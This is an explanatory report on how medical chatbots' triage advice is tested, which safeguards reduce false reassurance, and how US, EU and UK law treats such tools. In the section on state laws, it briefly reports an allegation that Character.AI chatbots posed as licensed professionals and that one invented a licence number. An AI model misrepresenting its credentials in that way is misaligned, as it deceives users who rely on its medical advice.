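Scores also depend on the judge that marks the replies, and scores from different set-ups can't be compared. According to Ismail and colleagues, OpenAI's judge scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, on a scale where random marking gets 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1. That was higher than the average physician's score in five of seven subject areas, so physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. When Inspect Evals ran o3 on 250 of the conversations with a small judge model, o3 scored 0.505 instead of the published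 0.60. Sampling error was only about 0.02, so the difference probably came from the judge or some other part of the set-up.

### Doctors' ratings and live traffic

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as the company's slower reasoning models on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. OpenAI had given the model to free users in May, so people who can't pay for a subscription can use it too.

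OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. They also found that it less often missed red flags or failed to ask for context it needed.

This is a more demanding comparison than one with doctors' quick replies on a forum, and the reviewers could recognise a missed red flag that a patient could not. But they were judging only text, and nobody followed the advice or learned what the illness turned out to be. Emergencies are probably rare in representative conversations, so a model could do badly on them and still get a high average rating.

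The third kind of evidence comes from real use. OpenAI's automated monitors look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health responses, and the share of responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. That is encouraging, and no laboratory test covers so many real conversations. But a flag is the monitor's opinion, so the flag rate depends on the monitor as well as on the model:

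flag rate = (share of responses with an error) × (share of those the monitor catches) + (share without an error) × (share of those it flags by mistake).

In a hypothetical example with no false flags, 10% of responses contain an error and the monitor catches 80% of them, so it flags 8% of responses. A new model halves the error rate to 5%, but its errors are subtler and the monitor catches only 46% of them, so it flags 2.3% of responses. The flag rate has fallen by 71%, although errors have fallen by only 50%. Shorter responses could also lower the flag rate because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. To rule out these explanations, doctors would have to check random samples of unflagged responses from before and after the change.

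A monitor for factual errors may also miss a harmful response if every sentence in it is true. For example, "Lifting often strains chest muscles, and most strains heal within weeks" contains no error, but it could lead someone having a heart attack to stay home.

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error on any subject. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. But users can report only the errors they notice, and someone a chatbot has wrongly reassured may not notice until much later, if at all.

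### Software that plays the patient

HealthBench gives the model a fixed conversation and scores one reply. In a simulated-patient test, a second program plays the patient and answers the chatbot's questions. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on the Personal Health Assistant, a symptom tool built on GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers work for Verily, the health company that built the tool.

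The researchers created cases from published protocols for telephone triage, using a language model to vary the patients' lives and medical histories. The program playing the patient had the whole case but revealed a fact only when the conversation prompted it. This can expose a tool's failure to ask for important facts, which a complete vignette hides by supplying them. If the woman with the sudden headache were one of the simulated patients, the tool would have to ask how the headache began.

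Five doctors were assigned to each case. Without seeing the tool's advice, they read the case description and the conversation and chose a disposition. The most common choice became the reference answer, and ties between levels generally went to the more urgent one. The final set had 772 cases, of which 770 had a usable reference answer:

| Reference answer | Tool: immediate care | Tool: non-urgent visit | Tool: self-care |
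|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (406) | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Non-urgent (305) | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care (59) | 0 | 23 | 36 |

The tool's accuracy is 84% if every correct answer counts equally, but the separate error rates are more useful. The tool under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent ones, and it over-triaged 11.0% of the cases where over-triage was possible. The doctors judged that 57 of the 93 patients it told to look after themselves needed a clinician. That proportion would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included few self-care cases.

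The limits set before the test were 5% for urgent under-triage, 15% for non-urgent under-triage and 30% for over-triage. The tool passed a limit only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its error rate lay below it. For urgent under-triage, that meant missing at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases, and the tool missed 28. It failed both under-triage limits and passed the over-triage limit. The company deserves some credit for publishing its own product's failure, and setting the limits in advance made that failure hard to dismiss.

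Most of the misses were in cases that the doctors had disagreed about. The tool under-triaged 3 of the 312 cases (1%) that all five doctors agreed were urgent, compared with 25 of the 94 other urgent cases (27%). The disputed cases may have been harder, or some of their reference answers may have been wrong. A test that reports only an overall rate does not show this difference.

The study also shows how reviewers can be too generous once they have seen an answer. When the tool didn't recommend immediate care, it listed five possible conditions. In 376 of 377 cases, a majority of the doctors who saw the list agreed that at least one condition was appropriate. When software compared the tool's list with the one each doctor had written independently, the two lists shared a condition only 76% of the time. The software may have missed some synonyms, and a doctor can reasonably accept a condition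 she hadn't thought of. Still, a reviewer who first reads a fluent explanation is likely to find fewer faults than one who has already worked out an answer.

Simulated patients are also easier to talk to than real ones. In the Oxford experiment, results with simulated patients poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues want a study with actual users before the tool goes into wider clinical use.

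### Which patients the errors affect

A model can miss every emergency and still have respectable accuracy. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested models on 300 real messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. The reference answer was self-care for 144 of them, a routine visit for 93, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours for 37, and emergency care for 26. A program that always answered self-care would be right 48% of the time and miss all 26 emergencies.

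Zhou and Li's main measure, macro-F1, prevents that trick. For each disposition, precision is the share of the model's choices of it that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases needing it that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average across the four dispositions, so emergencies count as much as self-care. But it still treats an error towards caution like an error towards danger. The researchers therefore reported several safety measures too, including emergency recall:

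| Model | Macro-F1 | Emergencies sent to emergency care | Urgent and emergency cases given at least urgent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.475 | 65% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 42% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.444 | 58% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.404 | 62% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini came last on macro-F1, but it had the lowest overall under-triage rate of the models tested, at 5.3%, and rated the fewest serious cases as able to wait for a routine visit. A clinic that wanted to avoid missing serious cases might reasonably choose it. However, all the models tested are small or old, and the reference answers were set by two researchers, not acting as clinicians, who corrected an AI's first attempt. The table is therefore better evidence about how to measure triage than about how well current chatbots do it.

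Severe under-triage means advice at least two levels below what the case needs, such as a routine visit for an emergency. None of the four models did this for any of the 26 emergency patients. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0% because its method repeatedly resamples those same 26 cases, which contain no errors. The true rate could still be around 11%.

The severe under-triage rate can't replace the ordinary one either, because an error of one level can kill a patient with ketoacidosis. In one test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but its severe rate would have been zero, since all those errors were off by a single level.

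### Testing the properties together

An answer can recommend the right action for a bad reason, and most tests would give it full marks. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the available tests of clinical reasoning in October 2026 and found none that covers all the parts of reasoning they considered important. Coverage was weakest for faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. They identified only one medical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed. Bolla and colleagues had published a similar experiment in September. Both studies used exam questions. The review's dimensions did not include whether sources support an answer, and it focused on patients' records rather than conversations with patients.

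The main kinds of test cover different properties:

| Test | Correctness | Use of the patient's evidence | Source support | Faithfulness | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Yes | Partly | No separate category | No | One reply to a fixed conversation |
| Verily's simulated patients | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Zhou and Li's patient messages | Yes | No | No | No | No |
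| SourceCheckup | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that edit or delete facts | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Combining results from separate tests doesn't show how many answers are sound in all five respects. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers pass on each of the five properties. The share that pass on all five could be as high as 90%, if the same answers fail on every property, or as low as 50%, if no answer fails on more than one. To find the actual share, testers have to check all five properties on the same answers.

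A test of unsupported explanations could start with two versions of the case of the man with the tight chest, differing in one decisive fact. In one, the tightness comes on with effort and eases with rest. In the other, it comes only when he twists or presses on the spot. Several clinicians would set the disposition for each version before seeing any chatbot's answer, and the testers would publish how far the clinicians disagreed. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a test that uses 217 such pairs from maternal and child health, in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. This avoids a weakness of many edited exam questions, where the original answer often remained acceptable after the edit.

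The simulated patient would mention the decisive fact only if the chatbot asked about it, and real people would play the patient in some conversations. The chatbot would have its usual search tools and answer in its normal format, because requiring a single-letter answer can change the measured error rate. Testers would score the final advice and report emergency recall and both kinds of under-triage separately.

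They would then check the explanation one statement at a time. "You strained a muscle" needs support from what the man reported, while "strains usually heal within weeks" needs a source that contains the claim. A correct diagnosis would not excuse an unsupported statement. Adding "possibly" would not be enough either, because the degree of doubt should match the evidence. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time.

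Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires more runs of the same case. Testers would change the facts the explanation cites, wherever they appear, and separately change things it doesn't mention, such as the man's remark that it's probably a pulled muscle. They would also repeat the unedited case to see how often the answer changes by chance. If deleting every mention of the boxes makes no difference but deleting his remark changes the advice from "rest for a week" to "go to hospital", the explanation was misleading about what determined the advice.

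Such a test would be expensive, mainly because it needs many emergencies. Even if a chatbot made no severe errors during testing, testers would need about 300 independent emergency cases to show with 95% confidence that its true rate of severe errors was below 1%. Rewordings of the same few patients would not count towards the 300. Model judges could do much of the statement-by-statement checking, but clinicians would have to check a sample of the judges' decisions, including cases where the judge found nothing wrong.

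## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

Developers can add safeguards against false reassurance at several points in a conversation. The chatbot can ask for missing facts before it gives advice. Instructions or fixed rules can guide how it decides how urgently someone needs care. It can withhold a diagnosis that the facts don't support, or add a warning to the reply. In some services, a clinician also checks the advice.

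### Asking before advising

A developer can make the model interview the patient before giving advice. The chatbot that told the man with the tight chest to rest never asked whether pressing on the tight area hurt. In Google's SymptomAI trial, the versions that interviewed users first listed the right condition more often than the version that let the user lead the conversation.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested how well such an interview covers red flags. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. It takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses and then asks questions to help tell them apart. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, each with ten red flags that examiners thought worth covering. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of them, while two groups of clinicians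 who interviewed the same actors by text covered 40% and 52%. The clinicians had no training in text consultations, and a good doctor wouldn't ask about every red flag in every case, so the comparison probably overstates the chatbot's advantage.

Prompting a model to gather more history can make its diagnoses worse. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which it lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They argue that the questions need a deliberate structure, and that picking the most informative question at each step isn't enough, because sometimes no single answer is decisive. For example, a sore calf or slight breathlessness may mean little alone, but together they suggest a blood clot that has travelled to the lung.

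Without such a structure, whether the patient gets a question depends on the model. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer in prose, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers included a question for the patient, compared with only 17% of Claude Opus 4.6's. A patient may also read the advice and close the app before reaching a question at the end of the reply.

### Serious or urgent

A patient with a breast lump may have cancer but can usually wait a few days for an appointment. Asthma attacks are common, but a patient having one may not be able to wait an hour. A model that confuses seriousness with urgency could send the first patient to the emergency department and tell the second to see a doctor the next day.

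Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote a long instruction to prevent this. It told the model to reason like an experienced frontline clinician, to separate how serious a condition may be from how soon the patient must be seen, and to choose one of four dispositions. They placed it before the 60 vignettes in patients' wording and ran each vignette once. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the two highest scores in the paper. But the researchers had also given the models the same messages without the instruction, and those results make the gain look much smaller:

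| Model | Free text | Asked only for a letter | With the triage instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 74.2% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 77.1% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 76.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 16 percentage points higher when instructed to separate seriousness from urgency than when it answered in free text. But the instruction also made it choose from a fixed list, and asking only for a letter produced all but 3.3 points of the gain, a difference of two vignettes out of 60. The Claude and Gemini models did worse with the instruction than when asked only for a letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 15 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that separating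 seriousness from urgency helps by itself.

Both Claude models scored higher with extended reasoning off (85.0% for Sonnet and 86.7% for Opus). With it on, they over-triaged more of the patients who reported only symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that a long instruction combined with long reasoning may make a model more cautious, but they offer this only as a hypothesis because they ran each set-up only once. The accuracy figures also don't show how many emergencies the models missed. A company using such an instruction would have to test it on each new model, because the same wording helped some models and hurt others.

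### Rules outside the model

Software that scans a reply for dangerous statements can't detect a warning that the model left out. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test based on 4,249 management decisions in which 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A fixed checklist can catch such omissions because it requires an answer about each danger sign, whether or not the model would have mentioned it.

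*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built from 314 guidelines that nurses use for telephone triage. The system uses retrieval and a language model to pick the guideline that fits a nurse's written notes. Each guideline contains yes-or-no questions, grouped by disposition from the most urgent to the least. The model answers every question from the notes, and a fixed rule then selects the disposition attached to the first "yes". In a simplified, invented guideline for headache, "Did it reach its worst within a minute?" would come under "go to the emergency department now". If that question got the first "yes", the rule would select the emergency department even if the model rated migraine as more likely.

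The researchers tested the system on 566 written cases, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

| Method | Correct disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Model reads the guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model searches the web and decides | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model decides alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline, and the fixed rule added about five points. But the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the cases, each to test a particular guideline question. Working alone, the model had to guess the correct disposition under those guidelines from many finely graded options. When it chose from only five levels of urgency, its accuracy rose to 67%. The gap between 47% and 95% therefore partly reflects whether the model had seen the guidelines, not only how safe its advice was.

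On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, ALLMTS's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that these vignettes left out details a nurse would have asked about. The system treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, the same mistake that would get the woman who didn't say how suddenly her headache began sent home. On the first set it often gave no answer, but on the second it gave most of its wrong answers confidently. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record an answer as unknown and ask the patient or pass the case to a nurse.

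A separate triage engine can also conduct the interview itself. Janiszewski and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Gellert and colleagues, in which a commercial engine of this type was about as accurate as rule-based telephone protocols on vignettes and equally safe. This suggests a general chatbot could pass symptoms to such an engine. The handover would have to be reliable, though, and ChatGPT's crisis banners, which are also separate from the model's text, appeared inconsistently.

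### Declining to diagnose

When a chatbot has too little information, it can tell the patient that the cause is uncertain. g-AMIE goes further by giving the patient no diagnosis or personal recommendation. A second model checks each reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contains such advice. Reviewers found no individual advice in 90% of g-AMIE's consultations, compared with 92% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants under the same restriction, and 72% for early-career doctors, who are used to giving advice during consultations. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

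A chatbot that gives neither a diagnosis nor advice on where to seek care is acceptable if a doctor will reply soon. It could be dangerous for someone alone with chest pain, who needs to know whether to go to hospital. A consumer chatbot should therefore be able to withhold the diagnosis and still recommend where to seek care and how urgently.

Withholding low-confidence answers also has a drawback, because many of them would have been right. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary-care system whose developers set a confidence threshold. Its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters above the threshold and 87.0% of those below it, so most of the diagnoses withheld under that threshold would have matched the clinician's.

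A chatbot that also sends every unclear case to hospital causes needless visits. In an example with invented numbers, 300 people give unclear accounts and nine of them have an emergency, so sending everyone causes 291 unneeded visits. If the chatbot first asks two more questions, it sends only 100 people, 92 of whom don't need to go, but one of the 200 who stay at home has an emergency. If a missed emergency counts as 50 unneeded visits, as in the earlier triage example, asking reduces the total harm from 291 units to 142, despite the miss. If the questions led to four misses, the total would be 295, and sending everyone would be slightly better.

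Stating uncertainty is gentler than refusing to answer, but it only helps if readers understand it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a language model to answer medical questions, some of them with information about its uncertainty. Several participants complained that they didn't know where the certainty values came from, and some didn't check the answers because they trusted the AI. Telling a man with a tight chest "I'm 70% sure" gives him little help in deciding what to do. It would be more useful to tell him that the chatbot can't distinguish a strain from a heart problem without a heart tracing, and where he can get one.

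### Disclaimers

The simplest safeguard is a one-sentence disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms.

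The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the later decline is large. However, Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which remained common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patient messages to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. More urgent cases more often received urgent advice, which is more useful than a standard disclaimer because it gives patients information about their own case. But a third of the messages described problems suitable for self-care, so some of the referrals were probably unnecessary.

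Results for newer models depend on the kind of question and on what counts as a disclaimer. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of low back pain, found a health disclaimer in every text answer from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. When the questions included images, 28% of answers across all the models tested had a disclaimer, and none of those from ChatGPT or Claude did. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Many of the models answered clinicians as a consulting colleague might, but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice.

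A disclaimer would help most if it appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have done little to help readers tell which answers to be careful about.

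It is also unclear how many readers become more careful after seeing a disclaimer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations, seven of which included a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. For one conversation with inaccurate advice about chest pain, only 42% of participants disagreed that the advice was accurate. The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because the conversations also differed in accuracy and tone. In addition, participants reported only what they would do, and no clinician had checked which advice was accurate. Even so, the results give no sign that disclaimers reliably protect people.

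A disclaimer can add credibility. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an older experiment with voice assistants, most participants took the disclaimer as a reminder to be careful, but one liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer". The man with the tight chest also can't tell from "I am not a doctor" which part of the answer to doubt.

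### When a clinician checks the advice

After g-AMIE's interviews, 20 experienced primary care doctors reviewed its work. For each case they saw the transcript, a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. They could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. They reviewed the work of the two clinician groups in the same way, without knowing who had done each interview.

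The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Independent doctors rated the overall result as good more often for g-AMIE (68%) than for the early-career doctors (35%) or the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (43%). Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The evidence that the review itself improved the advice is weaker. In 93% of g-AMIE's cases, the edits did not improve the diagnoses, and in 22% they made them worse. The reviewers had little room to improve the diagnoses, since g-AMIE's first diagnosis was already right in 82% of cases. They and the independent raters may also have wanted different things from a note. Some edits clearly mattered for safety. Reviewers often added a missing test or recommended more urgent care, and they corrected invented or missed details. In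 one case, g-AMIE had not accounted for a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

All of those patients were actors, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real ones. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. This version did suggest possible diagnoses, for the patient to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

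The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected a date. The first two filled gaps in safety advice that a patient at home would have had to notice alone. The true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The patients were also at low risk, because clinic staff had already decided they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health.

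AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56%. Some of this agreement may have come from doctors accepting AMIE's suggestion, because they received the list before the appointment and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found them as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective.

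The study had no comparison group. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger trial that will randomly assign patients, in collaboration with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Google has since launched the trial.

### Automation bias

A clinician's check protects patients only if the clinician rejects the machine's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can lead a clinician to follow a bad recommendation or overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Time pressure makes this bias worse. So does the machine's good record, because a reviewer who has approved 50 sound drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

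In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations help clinicians see where an AI model's reasoning went wrong. Clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Those explanations were highlighted areas on X-ray images, whereas a language model's explanations are prose, which is easier to argue with but also more persuasive.

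Sivanathan and colleagues describe a more recent study of a language model in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The system gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often by suggesting an unsuitable medicine or omitting an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly followed 59% of these recommendations, so harmful advice influenced care in nearly one encounter in 20. Follow-up found no resulting injuries. Some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the system, so the 59% doesn't measure automation bias alone. Still, trained clinicians missed or accepted more than half of the harmful advice.

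Doctors in Boston reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned after appointments that they had had no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary.

### Before the advice or after it

A reviewer who reads the advice before the patient does can prevent harm, but the patient has to wait. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Although 15 minutes is quick for a rash, it is slow for an emergency such as a heart attack, and the service excludes high-risk conversations.

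Auditors who review a sample of past conversations don't delay anyone's care, and they can spot patterns that no single case would reveal. But they can't help a patient who has already acted on the chatbot's advice, and they don't learn what the illness was unless they can follow up with the patient.

Neither arrangement covers someone who types symptoms into an ordinary chatbot, because that person has no assigned clinician and the answer arrives within seconds. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If a tenth of them described symptoms once and a clinician spent five minutes reviewing each answer, the reviews would take 2.5 million hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 60,000 clinicians.

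Auditing a sample is cheaper. If clinicians read one in 10,000 of those 30 million weekly conversations, they would read 3,000. A fault affecting 1% of replies would turn up about 30 times, often enough for the company to notice and fix it, but 300,000 people would have received the faulty advice that week.

### One conversation through the safeguards

In another version of the case, the man with chest tightness writes that it began when he carried boxes upstairs, is easing, and is probably a pulled muscle. Before advising him, the chatbot asks his age, whether he smokes, whether it hurts to press on the spot, whether the pain spreads, whether he feels breathless or sick, and whether this has happened before.

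He is 52 and smokes. The spot is a little sore when he presses it, and he has no other symptoms. But he felt the same tightness twice last week on the stairs, when he was carrying nothing.

The soreness makes a strain more likely, and a chatbot that stopped there might have told him to rest. The episodes last week matter more, because today's boxes can't explain them. Most of the possible causes are still harmless, but a heart problem could be dangerous within hours, so the instruction to judge urgency separately favours care now. A fixed rule that sends adults with new chest tightness on effort to the emergency department leads to the same result, whatever diagnosis the model prefers. The chatbot doesn't name a diagnosis, because nothing he can report from home would settle it. Instead of a general disclaimer, it tells him exactly what it can't determine. No clinician will read the reply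 before he does, so the reply has to be safe as it stands:

> Go to the emergency department now, and don't drive yourself. Call an ambulance instead if the tightness hasn't gone in five minutes, if it comes back or spreads, or if you feel breathless, sweaty, sick or faint. You have had this tightness three times in about a week, each time during physical effort, and today it is easing with rest. Carrying boxes today doesn't explain the tightness last week. I can't tell whether the cause is your heart or a muscle. Neither soreness when you press on your chest nor feeling better rules out a heart problem. A heart tracing and blood tests will help the doctors decide whether you need treatment today or can safely go home.

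## What does the law require, and who is liable?

No US regulator checks a consumer chatbot's medical advice before release. A chatbot's legal status depends largely on what the company says the product is for, so one that sends the man with the tight chest to hospital can have the same status as one that tells him to rest for a week.

### Intended use

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent mainly from the company's claims, but its regulations also let it consider the product's design and distribution. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is strong but not conclusive evidence that it isn't a device. A regulator could argue that a service built to read medical records and discuss symptoms has a medical purpose whatever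 its label says, and the company could respond that the same service also explains bills and plans workouts.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for software that isn't a device and asked them for advice in several clinical scenarios. The models kept to the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily produced the kind of specific advice that the FDA would regulate in a product sold for that purpose. Both models are now old, but the legal point still applies because a more capable model can give more device-like advice without its maker changing its claims about the product.

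Even if a chatbot were openly intended for medical use, the FDA might not review it. The agency's policy on mobile medical apps lists functions that may be devices but that the agency doesn't intend to regulate, because it considers their risk low. They include software that gives users a questionnaire about their symptoms and recommends a type of health facility. The FDA first published that policy in 2013, when symptom checkers followed fixed rules. To review chatbots' triage advice, it would have to reconsider this policy as well as the question of intent.

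Once a product is on the market, a US device maker must also report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused. A company whose chatbot isn't a device has no such duty, which is one reason nobody has a count of the harm.

### A basis that a professional can review

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, make its recommendations to a health care professional, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for them, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

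The last condition directly addresses unsupported explanations. If a program diagnoses the man with a strained muscle and gives no reason, the doctor can only trust it or ignore it. If it shows which symptoms and guideline it used, she can notice that exertion also brings on heart pain. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language. The FDA also treats urgency as a problem, since a doctor handling an emergency may have no time to review anything.

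But the condition requires only a basis that the doctor can review, which need not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Software might therefore satisfy the wording of the exemption by giving sound textbook reasons that played no part in its recommendation. The information on logic and validation could partly show how the model reached its answer, but only if it described tests of what changes the model's answers.

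The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible for a doctor who wants a direct answer, but it makes the quality of the software's stated basis for its recommendation more important, because the doctor no longer has a list of alternatives to consider.

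This exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so software intended to diagnose patients at home is a device even if it cites every source. A product for clinicians can avoid regulation by showing its reasoning to someone able to judge it. Disclaiming any medical purpose can be enough for a general chatbot, even though its users are much less able to judge its answers and the law doesn't require it to give any basis for them.

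### Licences and disclosure in the states

States regulate who may practise medicine, and some have begun to apply those rules to AI. Under a California law in force since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional reads the message first. The law covers health care providers, so it doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot answers the public directly.

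Since 1 January 2026, section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code has prohibited developers from using terms in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply its advice comes from a licensed human professional. A chatbot could not introduce itself as "Dr Lee, cardiologist", but it could probably still tell a user "you have most likely strained a muscle", because giving a confident diagnosis is different from claiming a licence.

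Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed professionals and that one invented a licence number, according to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The firm also lists Delaware's HB 191 and Tennessee's SB 1580 among new state laws that could affect tools that diagnose, recommend treatment or write personal health plans. It warns clinics that a doctor who approves an AI assessment without exercising independent judgement can be liable for negligence. A clinician who checks a chatbot's advice therefore also becomes answerable for it.

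### Europe and Britain

Whether the European Union's medical device rules apply to software also depends on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and promotional claims. Once software has a medical purpose, though, the EU is stricter. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess it before sale.

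The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The listing clearly suits software that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it is doubtful that it covers a general chatbot, because the Act defines a system's purpose by what its provider specifies.

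The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model built or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The existing British regulations place many software devices in the lowest class, which their makers can register without an outside assessment. A symptom checker with a stated medical purpose may therefore face less scrutiny in Britain than in the EU.

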